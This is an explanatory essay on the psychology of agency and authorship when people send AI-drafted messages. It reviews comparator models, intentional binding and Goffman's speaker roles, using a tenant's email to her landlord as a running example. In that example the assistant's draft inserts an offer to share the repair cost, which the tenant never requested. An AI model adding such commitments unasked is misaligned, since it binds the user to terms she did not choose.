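# Sense of agency and felt authorship when people act on machine-written words

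## What it can mean to say that a message is yours

The sense of agency is the experience of causing and controlling one's actions and their effects. Felt authorship is the experience of being the one who wrote or said something. Psychologists have mostly studied agency through small bodily actions, such as pressing a key and hearing a tone. In ordinary correspondence, people now send, post and sign messages that an AI system drafted. This raises questions about both agency and authorship, because it is not obvious in what sense those messages are theirs.

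Suppose a tenant gets an email from her landlord, who wants to send a plumber on Thursday to replace a leaking tap. She asks an AI assistant for a polite reply and tells it that the tap has leaked since March and that she can't do Thursday. In six sentences, the assistant thanks the landlord for the email, gives the date the leak began, turns down Thursday, suggests the following Monday, offers to discuss sharing the cost, and adds good wishes. The tenant changes Monday to Tuesday and presses Send.

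Whether the message is hers depends on which of five senses is meant. She caused it to be sent, since it would still be a draft if she had not pressed send. It perhaps feels a little like hers, the sentence about Tuesday more than the rest. Hers is the only name on it. She agrees with most of it, but she never meant to pay anything towards the tap and may have skimmed past the offer to do so. She must also answer for it, so if the landlord writes back to ask what share she has in mind, he will be right to ask her and not the assistant.

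### Causing something and feeling that one caused it

Researchers split the sense of agency into two levels. The feeling of agency is immediate and unreflective. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, calls it a "background buzz of control". The judgement of agency is the conclusion a person reaches afterwards, on reflection, about whether they caused something. Moore illustrates how the two can differ with a person alone in a room whose action has an unexpected result. The surprise makes her feel that she did not cause the result, but she concludes that she must have, since nobody else was there. The distinction is widely accepted, but there is little direct evidence for it. Braun, Debener and colleagues (2018), in *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, knew of only one experiment that had tested how the levels interact, which found that they could diverge.

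Neither level is a reliable record of who caused what. Moore's everyday example is the placebo button. A survey of pedestrian crossings in New York found that most of the buttons did nothing because the lights ran on timers, yet people press them and feel that they have changed the lights. People can also fail to feel in control even when they are the main cause, as *Rethinking personhood and agency* points out. For example, a tenant who has told her assistant to answer all routine mail may wake to find that it sent a reply overnight, and feel that it simply happened.

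When the tenant presses Send, the message leaves as she expected, so she will probably feel in control. But that feeling concerns the press and its immediate effect. In *Owning what one did not make*, a conceptual paper on creative work with AI, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that agency over choosing a candidate text may differ from agency over the details of how the text was made. The tenant has complete control over whether the email goes out, but she has only a veto over its offer to share costs, and she does not use it.

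### Three uses of "sense of ownership"

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", whether or not one legally owns it. The term comes from research on organisations, where an employee may speak of "my desk" or "my project" although both belong to the firm. Pierce, Kostova and Dirks, in *The State of Psychological Ownership*, apply the term to both material and immaterial things, so it can cover a paragraph as well as a desk. They trace the feeling to motives such as wanting to be effective, to know who one is, and to have a place of one's own.

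Neuroscientists mainly use "sense of ownership" for the feeling that a hand, a limb or a whole body is one's own, though some authors extend it to feelings and thoughts. The standard experiment is the rubber hand illusion. The participant's real hand lies out of sight while the experimenter strokes it and a visible rubber hand in the same rhythm, and most participants come to feel that the rubber hand belongs to them. This feeling does not require control. Jahanian Najafabadi, Longo and Liepelt (2026), in *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan*, note that it is also present in involuntary movements. If somebody lifts my arm, I still feel that the arm is mine.

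Experimenters have also separated the experiences of ownership and agency. In one set-up that Braun and colleagues describe, a thin rod joined the participant's hidden finger to the finger of an artificial hand, so that the two moved together. Ownership of the hand depended mainly on whether it lay in an anatomically possible position. Agency depended mainly on whether the participant, rather than the experimenter, moved the finger. When the conditions allowed both experiences, each strengthened the other. These results can't be applied directly to email, because a draft has no anatomical position and people don't experience it as part of their body.

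Research on writing adds a third use. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) use "sense of ownership" to cover a person's feeling that she is the author of a text, her feeling that she owns it, and some sense of control over the product. Grouping these is reasonable for a questionnaire, but a person can have one of these feelings without the others. A tenant who copied a complaint letter from a tenants' union years ago and has since sent it to three landlords may think of it as "my letter" while knowing that she did not write it. A clerk who composed the landlord's standard reply may remember writing every word and still feel that it belongs to the office. Someone who forwards a chain letter has agency without psychological ownership, because she controls the forwarding but feels no claim on the letter.

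### Names, agreement and reasons

Declared authorship is the public fact of whose name is on a text when somebody sends or publishes it. A person can have declared authorship without felt authorship, or the reverse. Draxler and colleagues ran two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people worked with short personal postcard texts from GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. Participants tended not to regard themselves as the owners or authors of what the model had written, but they also tended not to credit the AI when they published it. The studies show that declared and felt authorship can differ, but the size of the effect may not carry over to a message in a tenancy dispute, because the model is now several generations old and a postcard commits its sender to very little. Hong and colleagues give an example of the reverse case, in which a secretary composes an email that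 goes out under a manager's name. The secretary can feel like the email's writer, and can even feel that it is "mine", without being named anywhere on it.

Agreeing with a message is also separate from writing it or feeling like its author. A person who signs a petition may agree with every line without having written any of it. A debater may write a speech, feel like its author, and believe the opposite of what it argues.

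Answerability means being the person who can properly be asked to explain and defend a text. The idea comes from moral philosophy. In *Deep Responsibility*, Angela Smith holds that a person is responsible for something when it would be intelligible to ask her for the reasons that justify it. Philosophers dispute how much of responsibility this covers. David Shoemaker has argued that moral practice contains three distinct conceptions of responsibility, which roughly concern whether an act expresses the person, whether she owes reasons for it, and whether others may hold her to account. *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Smith 2012) defends a unified account against him. For a message, the narrower question of who owes the reasons usually matters most, and a name on the text does not settle it. If a stranger breaks into the tenant's account and writes to the landlord, the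 email carries her name but she doesn't have to justify what it says. An unsigned notice from "the lettings team" names nobody, but somebody there approved it and can be asked to justify it.

A person can also owe an answer for a message without having one to give. *Answerability Without Answers* (2014) defines answering for something as giving reasons that at least purport to justify it. The tenant is answerable for the offer to share the plumber's bill because she sent it, but she has no reasons to give for it because she did not know it was there.

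Because of that gap, we need another term besides the feelings and the signature. Real ownership of a text means knowing what it says, having had the power to change it, endorsing it and being able to give reasons for it. Someone who lacks one of these cannot fully stand behind the words. Ownership comes in degrees and can vary from sentence to sentence. The tenant really owns the sentence about Tuesday, and probably the one about March. For the cost offer, she met only one condition, the power to change the words. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) applies a similar standard to research writing. Under that standard, a signature that leaves out the model does not show that the signer has taken on the reasons for the model's sentences. To take them on, the researcher must be able to explain how she checked, changed or rejected the sentences, and must have the authority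 to revise the result when new evidence turns up.

Feeling in control of a message is no substitute for checking it. *To cheat or not to cheat?*, on students' use of AI, separates felt agency from the checking a student does, and argues that someone can rely heavily on the tool while feeling fully in charge of it. Software could unintentionally widen this gap. Draxler and colleagues found that people felt more ownership of a text when they had more influence over it. A drafting tool that let the tenant pick a greeting and a closing line would give her some influence, and might well make the email feel more like hers, even if she left the offer to pay exactly as the tool wrote it.

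### Animator, author, principal

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) observed that when we call someone the speaker, we usually treat three roles as one. The animator, which he also calls "the talking machine", utters the words. The author selects "the sentiments that are being expressed" and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words state, "someone who is committed to what the words say". In a typical lecture, one person fills all three roles. Someone who reads a deposition aloud animates another person's words and takes no position by doing so. An interpreter at a political speech may animate words that a third person wrote and to which the politician is committed.

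Goffman was writing about talk. *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship* (O'Driscoll and McGreal, 2026) extends his roles to written text, where a keyboard and a delivery service replace the voice, and allows several parties to share a role. The extended scheme covers a typist, a president with a speechwriter, and the tenant.

| Situation | Animator | Author | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
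| A typist types a letter that a manager dictates | Typist | Manager | Manager |
| A president delivers a speechwriter's text | President | Speechwriter | President, often on behalf of a government |
| The tenant edits an assistant's draft and presses Send | Tenant, assistant and mail service | Mostly the assistant; the tenant for her brief and her edit | Tenant |
| An assistant answers the landlord by itself, under a standing instruction | Assistant and mail service | Assistant | Tenant |

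Putting an AI assistant in the author column describes the work it did. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) surveys the separate dispute over whether it deserves the title. Some philosophers describe the output as "authorless works", while others propose a kind of co-authorship between user and system. The survey finds a tension in the second group, who often deny that the system is an author because it only seems to meet the conditions, but then offer it another role that normally belongs to humans. Goffman's scheme doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because the author in his sense is whoever or whatever selected the words. In the tenant's email, that was mostly the assistant.

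O'Driscoll and McGreal go further and rename Goffman's author the "designer", who works out how to say what the principal has to say. The human would then supply the meaning and the machine the form. The landlord email doesn't fit this division well, because the draft added new content, the offer to share the cost. Goffman's own definition fits better here, since his author selects sentiments as well as words. O'Driscoll and McGreal concede that their model simplifies, because people often find out what they want to say by writing it down. A tenant who receives a finished draft misses some of that process.

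Goffman's principal is both someone whose beliefs the words express and someone whom the words commit. The two coincide when the president believes the words. The tenant's offer commits her, at least until she withdraws it, but doesn't express her beliefs. So even after identifying the principal, we need to ask separately whether she agrees with the message and whether she is answerable for it. None of the three roles captures whether the message feels like hers, since they describe positions in an exchange and not experiences.

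### Where the words come from

A language model is trained on a very large body of text to estimate how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, given the text so far. To draft the reply, it starts with the landlord's email and the tenant's instruction, adds a likely next fragment, and repeats until the message is complete. Further training steers it towards text that carries out instructions, but it has no information about what this tenant is willing to pay unless somebody provides it. The draft can still include an offer to share costs, because such an offer is plausible in a conciliatory letter.

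People use such models in ways that leave them very different amounts to decide:

- **Word suggestions.** The keyboard offers the next word and the writer takes it or types on. Draxler and colleagues trace the method to aids for people with motor or cognitive impairments.
- **Phrase and sentence completion.** Gmail's Smart Compose continues a sentence that the writer has begun. It blends a general model with one trained on the user's own sent mail, which is a form of personalisation: adjusting a model's output to a user's own writing style or personal facts.
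- **Ready-made replies.** Google's Smart Reply offers short complete answers, so that the person may write nothing at all.
- **Rewriting.** The person writes a draft and asks for a shorter, warmer or more formal version.
- **Whole drafts.** The person describes what she wants and receives a finished text to edit or approve, as the tenant did.
- **Sending agents.** An assistant with access to a mailbox reads incoming messages, writes the answers and sends them, with or without asking first.

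Even short suggestions can supply content. Draxler and colleagues review earlier work in which writers treated suggested words as predictions of what they were about to type, but suggested phrases more as ideas. A whole draft presents its ideas together, and the writer makes a single decision about all of them.

When an agent sends messages itself, the person's decision may come before the message exists. If the tenant's assistant had answered the landlord overnight, her name would still be on the reply and he would still come to her about the plumber's bill, but she could not have agreed to a sentence she had never seen. O'Driscoll and McGreal keep the human in the role of principal because she decides which generated content to include, edit and stand behind. The tenant would have made no such decision about this email. The permission she gave beforehand, perhaps weeks before the tap came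 up, would be what connected her to it.

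## How the mind decides that it caused something

When the tenant presses Send and the email leaves, she does not wonder who sent it. Many other things happen on her screen that she did not cause, so her mind must have some way of telling the difference. The two older accounts of how it does this are based on the control of movement and on how people infer causes, and later accounts combine them. Nearly all the evidence comes from simple actions such as moving a finger or a cursor, so we need to consider whether each account also applies to a sentence that a machine wrote.

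### Predicting a movement and checking the result

The comparator model began as a theory of motor control. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it keeps a copy, known as the efference copy, and uses it to predict what the movement will look and feel like. It then compares this prediction with the signals that arrive from the eyes, skin and joints as the muscles move. If the two match closely, the person registers the event as "I did that", and if they differ a lot, as something that came from outside.

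A mechanism like this is fast and needs no reasoning. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, point out that if people had to work out afterwards which sensations they had caused, even a tiny delay would make their surroundings look unstable. Crickets, which probably have no concepts to reason with, can also tell the sensations they produce from those they do not.

Braun and colleagues consider the comparator model well supported as a theory of movement but less so as a theory of agency. Some people who have lost a limb feel that they can still move it, although no signals can arrive from it. In the "helping hands" experiment, participants watched themselves in a mirror while someone behind them moved their own arms where the participants' arms would normally appear. Participants who heard each instruction in advance reported a sense of agency for these movements,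 although their own arms stayed still. *Action prediction modulates self–other integration in joint action* replicated this kind of effect, but it had disappeared by the time participants finished a further task. Defenders of the model can suppose that the brain simulates the missing signals. Braun and colleagues conclude that the difficult cases require many such assumptions but do not refute the model.

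For the tenant, the comparison covers only the keypress, which matches its prediction perfectly. Her brain issued no command for the words in the assistant's offer to share the cost of the plumber, so it had no copy from which to predict them. The match therefore doesn't show whether the sentence is hers.

### A thought with no visible rival

In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, then psychologists at the University of Virginia, proposed that people infer their own agency in much the same way as they infer that one billiard ball made another move after seeing it strike the other. A thought seems to have caused an action when it comes just before the action (priority), it matches the action (consistency), and nothing else looks like the cause (exclusivity).

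Their example is a tree on a windless day. You think a certain branch is about to move, and it does. You look away, look back, have the same thought, and it moves again. By now you would probably feel that you were moving it. You would not feel this if the branch had moved before you thought of it, if something else had moved instead, or if you noticed a lumberjack pushing it.

Priority has a time limit, though Wegner and Wheatley could only estimate it. A thought tends to drift after about three seconds, and people can hold an item in short-term memory for at most about thirty seconds without rehearsing it. Even a careful plan would therefore add little to the feeling of having willed an act unless the person recalled it just before acting.

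According to the theory, the tenant in the email example should feel more responsible for sending the offer than for composing it. Suppose she reads the sentence about sharing the cost and presses Send two seconds later. She thought of the offer just before sending it, and the thought matched what went out, so she has good grounds for feeling that she made the offer. But she first had that thought when she read the words, too late for it to seem like their cause. The assistant is also an obvious rival cause of the wording. *Rethinking personhood and agency* reports that people's own sense of agency tends to fall when they see an AI system as more of an agent, even if their actual control stays the same, as the exclusivity condition would predict.

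### The I Spy experiment

Wegner and Wheatley tested the priority condition on 51 undergraduates. Each sat facing the experimenters' confederate, who posed as another participant. The two rested their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse and together moved a cursor in slow circles over a photograph of about fifty small toys. After roughly thirty seconds, music in the headphones signalled them to stop. The participant then marked a point on a line running from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the experimenters converted the mark into a score from 0 to 100.

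The participant also heard a word on each trial, supposedly as a distraction. The confederate instead heard secret instructions, which on four trials were to steer the cursor to a particular toy, such as a swan, and stop there. The participant heard the toy's name 30 seconds before, 5 seconds before, 1 second before or 1 second after this forced stop. On the remaining trials, the confederate let the participant choose where to stop.

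Participants rated the forced stops as 52% intended on average, compared with 56% for the free ones. Ratings for forced stops were higher when the name came 5 seconds or 1 second beforehand than when it came 30 seconds beforehand or 1 second afterwards. Reimer (2020), in *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis*, reports that they peaked at up to 65% when the name came 1 second beforehand.

Participants might have helped to steer towards the toys they heard named, so Wegner and Wheatley checked the free stops. Participants stopped an average of 7.60 centimetres from a toy when they had heard its name and 7.83 centimetres from it when they had heard the name of something not on the screen. The difference was not significant, which suggests that hearing a toy's name did not by itself make them steer towards it.

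The statistical evidence is thin. The confederate could not always force the stop cleanly, and after the experimenters discarded the failed trials, each of the four timings had only 27 to 40 usable ratings. Only eight participants had them for all four timings. The rise and fall with timing was significant at the 5% level, but not by much (F(1, 47) = 5.00).

Reimer's main objection is that participants could have been rating how much their hands had contributed, since two people were pushing the same board and responding to each other's pushes. A participant may then have misjudged the effect of her hand, which is a different mistake from thinking that her thought had caused the stop. The similar averages for forced and free stops fit this interpretation well, but it does not explain the effect of timing, or why hearing "swan" at the right moment should make a participant's hand seem to have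 done more. Participants told the experimenters that they often searched the screen for the toys they heard named, and this searching may have contributed to the timing effect.

Wegner and Wheatley also concluded, much more broadly, that the experience of conscious will is an illusion. Walter (2014), in *Willusionism, epiphenomenalism, and the feeling of conscious will*, finds no empirical evidence that justifies calling free will an illusion on such grounds. Bonicalzi and Haggard (2019), in *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, accept that people misattribute actions in ambiguous situations, such as when several agents contribute to one outcome, but deny that every sense of agency is therefore inferred after the fact. So the experiment supports the more modest claim that a well-timed thought can increase the credit a person takes when it is unclear who did something. Writing with an AI tool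 can be unclear in this way, especially when person and machine alternate within a sentence. The tenant's case is clearer, because she saw a complete draft appear.

### A feeling, then a judgement

Observations from brain surgery are hard for both accounts to explain. *Sense of agency in health and disease* (Moore and Fletcher, 2012) describes a study in which surgeons stimulated the brains of seven patients. Weak stimulation of one region in the parietal cortex made patients feel an intention to move. Stronger stimulation there made them report that they had moved, although nobody could detect any movement. Strong stimulation of part of the premotor cortex made patients move, but they reported no experience of moving. When patients reported a movement that hadn't happened, there was nothing to compare with a prediction and no action that a thought could seem to have caused.

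Synofzik and colleagues think that each older account goes wrong by overlooking the difference between the feeling and the judgement of agency. In their two-step account, the brain first combines several cues into the feeling. The person may then form a judgement based on the feeling, her beliefs, the setting and social norms. The comparator model deals only with predictions and sensory signals, so it explains little about the judgement. Wegner's theory fits the judgement better but doesn't explain the feeling.

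*Narrators and comparators* (2007) similarly proposes that comparators explain the experience of acting, while a person's story about herself helps explain her judgements. Synofzik and colleagues doubt that comparators fully explain even the experience. They cite an experiment in which people perceived an action differently depending on whether the outcome that followed was pleasant or unpleasant.

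On the two-step account, the tenant has a feeling of agency for sending the email as soon as she sends it. She may form no judgement about whether she made the offer until the landlord asks, "Did you say you'd share the cost?" She will then draw on her knowledge that the assistant drafted the email, that she read it quickly and that she pressed Send. She could reasonably answer "I suppose I did" or "No, that was the software", and the feeling she had when she pressed Send does not determine which answer she gives.

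### Weighing the cues

If the brain combines several cues, it needs some way of deciding how much each should count. The cue integration approach borrows a rule from research on perception. Each cue gives an estimate, and the brain weights that estimate by its reliability, so that a noisy cue counts for less. For cue *i*, with variance σ_i², the weight is:

w_i = (1/σ_i²) / Σ(1/σ_j²)

The combined estimate is the sum of each cue's estimate multiplied by its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Moore and Fletcher describe an experiment in which people judged an object's size by sight and touch together. Sight dominated until the experimenters made the picture noisier, and then touch had more influence, as the rule predicts.

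Suppose the tenant rates, from 0 to 100, how far the sentence saying that the tap has leaked since March is her own doing. One cue is how well the sentence fits what she meant to say, which suggests 80, and another is that she saw the assistant produce the words, which suggests 20. The table shows her rating if she had a clear idea of what she wanted to say and if she had only a vague one.

| Her idea beforehand | Fit with what she meant (80) | Saw the assistant write it (20) | Combined estimate |
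|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | σ = 10, weight 0.8 | σ = 20, weight 0.2 | 68 |
| Vague | σ = 40, weight 0.2 | σ = 20, weight 0.8 | 32 |

In the first row, the reliabilities are 1/100 and 1/400, so the first cue gets four times the weight of the second. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68. In the second row, the cues' estimates are the same, but the first cue is so much noisier that the weights swap and the combined estimate falls to 32. The combined estimate is also less noisy than either cue alone, with a standard deviation of about 9 in the first row and 18 in the second.

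Applying the rule to text is only an illustration with invented numbers, and no experiment described here measures how reliable the cues to who wrote a sentence are. The rule also assumes that the cues measure the same thing in the same units and that their errors are independent. Sight and touch can both estimate the width of a block, but it is less clear that a sentence's fit with what the tenant meant and its having come from the assistant are measurements of the same quantity.

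Moore and Fletcher prefer a Bayesian version, which adds what the person expected before any cue arrived. If A stands for "I am the agent", *m* for a signal from the motor system and *b* for the felt position of the body, then:

P(A | m, b) ∝ P(m | A) × P(b | A) × P(A)

The last term, P(A), is the prior expectation, and a strong prior can largely determine the result. By analogy, someone who has written all her own letters for forty years may start out more inclined to believe she wrote a given letter than someone whose assistant answers most of her mail.

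For bodily actions, motor signals usually have the most influence because they tend to be fast and precise. One experiment compared movements that participants made themselves with movements imposed on them. Hearing the outcome in advance affected both, but it affected the imposed movements more, where the motor signals were weaker. The experiment used intentional binding, an indirect measure that may partly reflect causation in general rather than agency. Moore and Fletcher call the evidence for their approach convincing but indirect, and suggest that experimenters vary the reliability of two agency cues independently. Braun and colleagues add that the theory does not specify how many cues there are, which makes it hard to falsify. That problem would be worse for text, where a researcher free to choose both the cues and their variances could fit almost any result.

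### Levels of intention

A person can control an action at one level and not at another. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie divides intentions by the part they play in an action. Pacherie (2008) sets out a dynamic model that links these intentions to the brain's control of movement. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, summarise its three levels:

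- **Distal intentions** set an abstract or long-term goal and start the planning. The tenant intends to get the tap fixed on a day that suits her.
- **Proximal intentions** fit the plan to the present situation. She intends to accept this draft now, with Tuesday in place of Monday.
- **Motor intentions** guide the movement as it happens. Her finger travels to the button and presses it.

The email fulfills her intentions at all three levels, but none of them includes an offer to share the cost. If she had typed the reply herself, she would have had to intend that offer, at least briefly, before writing it.

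Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, argues that research has concentrated on the later stages of this process. Kong distinguishes agency over outcomes ("I made the light turn on"), over actions ("I controlled how my hand moved") and over decisions ("I chose this option"). Decision-level agency is the experience of originating a decision and committing to it, and it can occur without movement, as when someone decides to say nothing. Kong considers this level urgent because generative AI can shape a choice before the person moves, by making some options more prominent and by adapting its suggestions during the conversation. The user may feel in full control of clicking on an option even though the system shaped their intention to click on it.

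Some evidence suggests that people can feel agency without moving. Kong cites an experiment in which participants believed that either a movement or a particular thought was triggering a sound. They reported about as much agency for the thought as for the movement. But Kong's larger proposal is still theoretical. Kong predicts that AI suggestions will lower people's ratings of agency over their decisions without changing measures of agency over outcomes. Kong proposes testing this by comparing choices people make alone with choices they adopt after an AI agent strongly suggests them, but reports no results.

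AI drafts also complicate the definition, which combines originating a decision with committing to it. The tenant both originated and committed to the decision to refuse Thursday. She committed to the cost offer when she sent the email, but she did not originate it. A single rating of "decision-level agency" would not separate the two, so an experiment on drafting would need to ask about each.

### Where sentences differ from movements

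Theories of the sense of agency for movements do not extend easily to the effects of those movements. Christensen and Grunbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, distinguish the sense of agency for a movement from the sense of agency for an external event, such as a tone that follows a keypress. They argue that the comparator model grew out of research on movements, while the standard experiments study only external events. A sentence in a machine-written draft is even less closely tied to the movement than a tone is, because the same button press would have sent any other sentence.

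People who write for themselves often don't know their exact words until they have written them, so a sentence does not necessarily feel foreign just because the person did not predict it. If writers compare anything, they probably compare the meaning of the sentence with a rough idea of what they wanted to say. Kong suggests that the brain makes predictions at several levels, including the level of intentions, which might allow for such a comparison. But in Kong's account, the brain predicts the person's own state of commitment at that level, not the content of a text.

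The timing differs too. In I Spy, a gap of thirty seconds between the word and the stop was enough to lower the ratings. Someone drafting an email may give the assistant an instruction, answer the phone, and read the result ten minutes later. The thought behind the instruction helped cause the text, but it falls far outside the window that Wegner and Wheatley proposed. Their theory would predict a weak feeling of agency, although the writer can reread her instruction and bring the thought back to mind.

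Unlike a tone, a sentence makes a claim or a promise that a person can disagree with, so a person can expect a sentence without wanting to say it. After a year with the same assistant, the tenant may know that it usually adds a conciliatory offer and may predict the offer about the plumber before it appears. In the comparator model, a match between prediction and outcome points to agency because the prediction comes from the person's own motor command, but the tenant's prediction would come from having read the assistant's earlier emails.

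## What people feel when a computer carries out their instruction

When the tenant tells her assistant that she can't do Thursday, her only action is to send the instruction, and the computer writes the email. She probably feels that she set the assistant going, but it is harder to find out whether that feeling extends to the email. If a researcher asks her, she has to reflect, so her answer is a judgement of agency. Researchers have therefore looked for a sign of the feeling that doesn't depend on people's reports of it. They most often use intentional binding, in which an action and its effect seem closer together in time than they were.

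### Measuring agency by asking about time

Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras of University College London reported the effect, called intentional binding, in 2002. As NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) explains, they paired a button press with a tone and found that the gap between the two seemed shorter when the press was voluntary. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch instead, the gap seemed longer than it was.

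Experimenters measure binding in two main ways. In the Libet clock method, the participant watches a clock hand rotate and presses a key whenever she likes, and a tone usually follows 250 milliseconds later. She then reports where the hand was when she pressed the key or when she heard the tone. On baseline trials, she either presses the key and no tone follows, or hears a tone without pressing the key. In *Social Transmission of Experience of Agency*, 64 participants judged their keypress to be 66 milliseconds later, on average, when it produced a tone, and judged the tone to be 105 milliseconds earlier when they had produced it. With a 250-millisecond gap, those shifts would make the interval seem only 79 milliseconds long (250 − 66 − 105).

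Interval estimation is quicker. The participant simply says how many milliseconds passed between the two events, and the experimenter calculates:

error = estimated interval − actual interval

Someone who estimates a 400-millisecond gap at 350 milliseconds has an error of −50, meaning the gap seemed shorter than it was. A negative error alone doesn't show binding, because people also underestimate gaps they had no part in. In an experiment in *No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of ‘Intentional’ Binding* (Kong, Aberkane and colleagues, 2023 preprint, published in a psychology journal in 2024), participants listened to pairs of tones that were 450 milliseconds apart on average, and their average estimate was 336 milliseconds. To show binding, an experimenter needs a larger underestimate than in a suitable comparison.

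People also tend to underestimate long gaps by more than short ones. Some experimenters correct for this by fitting a line that predicts the error from the length of the gap, and then analysing what the line leaves unexplained:

residual = error − (a + b × actual interval)

If people typically underestimate a 600-millisecond gap by 60 milliseconds and one participant underestimates it by 100, her residual is −40. A residual of zero would mean that her error was typical for a gap of that length, not that her estimate was accurate.

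### Does binding depend on intention?

Several researchers doubt that binding has anything to do with intention. Buehner and Humphreys (2009) found that an intentional action did not produce binding unless it caused the second event. Kirsch and colleagues, in *Intentional binding is unrelated to action intention* (2019), used the Libet clock and found no difference in binding between voluntary and involuntary movements once participants could predict both equally well. Earlier experiments had often compared a keypress that the participant timed herself with a movement that surprised her.

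Kong and colleagues tested the same idea with interval estimation. In one condition, participants pressed a key when they chose. In another, the experimenter pushed the participant's finger onto the key. In the third, participants didn't move and only heard or saw a first event. In every condition, a cross disappeared from the screen shortly before the first event, so participants could always tell it was coming. The second event was a tone in one experiment and a light bulb coming on in the other. Each analysis included 43 participants.

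| What started the interval | Average estimate, tone | Average estimate, light |
|---|---|---|
| The participant pressed the key | 287 ms | 245 ms |
| The experimenter pushed the participant's finger down | 303 ms | 238 ms |
| A tone or an image, with no movement | 336 ms | 274 ms |

If intention shortened the interval, the estimates in the top row should be lower than those in the middle row. Kong and colleagues compared the rows with Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a difference than no difference. They took values above 3 as substantial evidence for a difference and values below 1/3 as substantial evidence against one. The Bayes factor for voluntary versus passive presses was 0.15 for the light, which is evidence that intention made no difference, and 0.82 for the tone, which is inconclusive. In both experiments, voluntary presses did give shorter estimates than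 the condition without movement.

One earlier experiment that also made the passive movement predictable suggests the opposite. It found binding at gaps of 600 milliseconds, though not at 250. But its keys pushed participants' fingers upwards, so a passive movement felt different from a press.

The critics disagree about what does cause binding. Buehner and Humphreys think people perceive events as closer in time when they see them as cause and effect. Kong and colleagues attribute binding to prediction and to the way people combine sensations from the moving finger with the sound or light. In *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception*, Kirsch and Kunde (2022) propose that signals from the body and from outside it attract each other when the brain treats them as belonging together, and that the more reliable signal has more influence. The cue integration approach uses the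 same weighting rule to explain agency, but Kirsch and Kunde use it to explain the timing without referring to agency.

If the critics are right, a shortened interval shows only that a person has linked two events. The experiments would still show which events in a chain people link, and people's explicit ratings of control or responsibility would be unaffected. But researchers could no longer use binding to show whether someone felt in control.

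Even researchers who accept the measure have reasons for caution. Render, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2024), in *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study*, note that indirect measures of agency don't seem to capture the same thing and often don't match what people report. Binding also describes groups better than individuals. The conference abstract *Intentional binding* reports that 15 of 35 people in one dataset, and 11 of 20 in another, showed a shift in the wrong direction for either the action or its outcome.

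### Giving orders to people and machines

Psychologists studied instructions to other people before they studied instructions to computers. *Action and perception in social contexts* (Pfister, Obhi and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments in which two participants sat side by side. The "leader" pressed a key at a moment of her choosing, a tone sounded up to 600 milliseconds later, and the "follower" pressed another key as soon as he heard it. Leaders gave shorter estimates than followers for the gap between the leader's keypress and the tone, and also for the gap between the tone and the follower's keypress. The second result suggests that leaders experienced the follower's reaction as an effect of their own action.

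In a second experiment, the follower's keypress produced a further tone. Leaders again gave shorter estimates for the two earlier gaps, but not for the gap between the follower's keypress and this final tone. Pfister and colleagues suggest this may be because leaders knew the follower had caused the tone, because it came too late, or because too many events came in between. The effects were small. Leaders and followers differed significantly overall in both experiments, but the tests on the separate gaps were one-tailed, and three of the four positive results would have missed the usual 5% threshold in a two-tailed test.

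In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) gave people who issued orders a more serious decision than Pfister's leaders, who could decide only when to press. Participants took turns as commander, agent and "victim". The commander told the agent whether to give the victim a painful electric shock, and each shock earned the commander and the agent five cents. In another condition, the agent decided and the commander only watched. The commander and the agent then each estimated the time between the agent's keypress and a tone that accompanied the outcome.

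Agents' estimates averaged 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 when they followed orders. Commanders' estimates hardly changed, averaging 477 milliseconds when they gave the orders and 475 when they watched. Yet commanders rated their responsibility for the orders they gave at 81.5%, not significantly below the 89% that agents reported when they chose freely. When agents followed orders, they rated their responsibility at 41%.

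The agents' results are difficult to explain by causation alone, because their own keypress caused the outcome in both conditions. The commanders' results are easier to explain without agency, because the interval they judged began with someone else's movement. In a second experiment, Caspar and colleagues had commanders press a key to send their orders and estimate the time from that keypress to the tone. Their estimates still didn't depend on whether the agent had to obey, although these intervals were longer and more variable because they included the agent's reaction time. Commanders rated their responsibility at 90% when agents had to obey and 42% when agents could refuse. Caspar and colleagues suspect that commanders report responsibility partly because they know they ought to feel it.

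People may treat orders to a machine differently from orders to a person. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 48 participants chose whether to order shocks. In one condition a person pressed the button, and in another a simple robot did. In a third, participants passed on the experimenter's orders to a person. Their interval estimates were about the same in all three conditions, but their responsibility ratings averaged 86% with the robot, 76% with the person and 56% when they only passed orders on. People therefore took more responsibility when they gave the order to a machine, but this robot made no choices of its own, which makes it less like an assistant that decides to offer the landlord money.

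### When the computer does part of the work

A computer can also help with an action while the person is still performing it. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, summarise an experiment by Coyle and colleagues (2012) that varied how much help people received. People kept their sense of agency with a little help but lost some of it with a lot, even when the help got them to their goal. Berberian and colleagues (2012) found something similar with automation in aviation. Neither experiment involved composing text, but if the result carries over to writing, an assistant could improve the tenant's email and still leave her feeling less in control of it.

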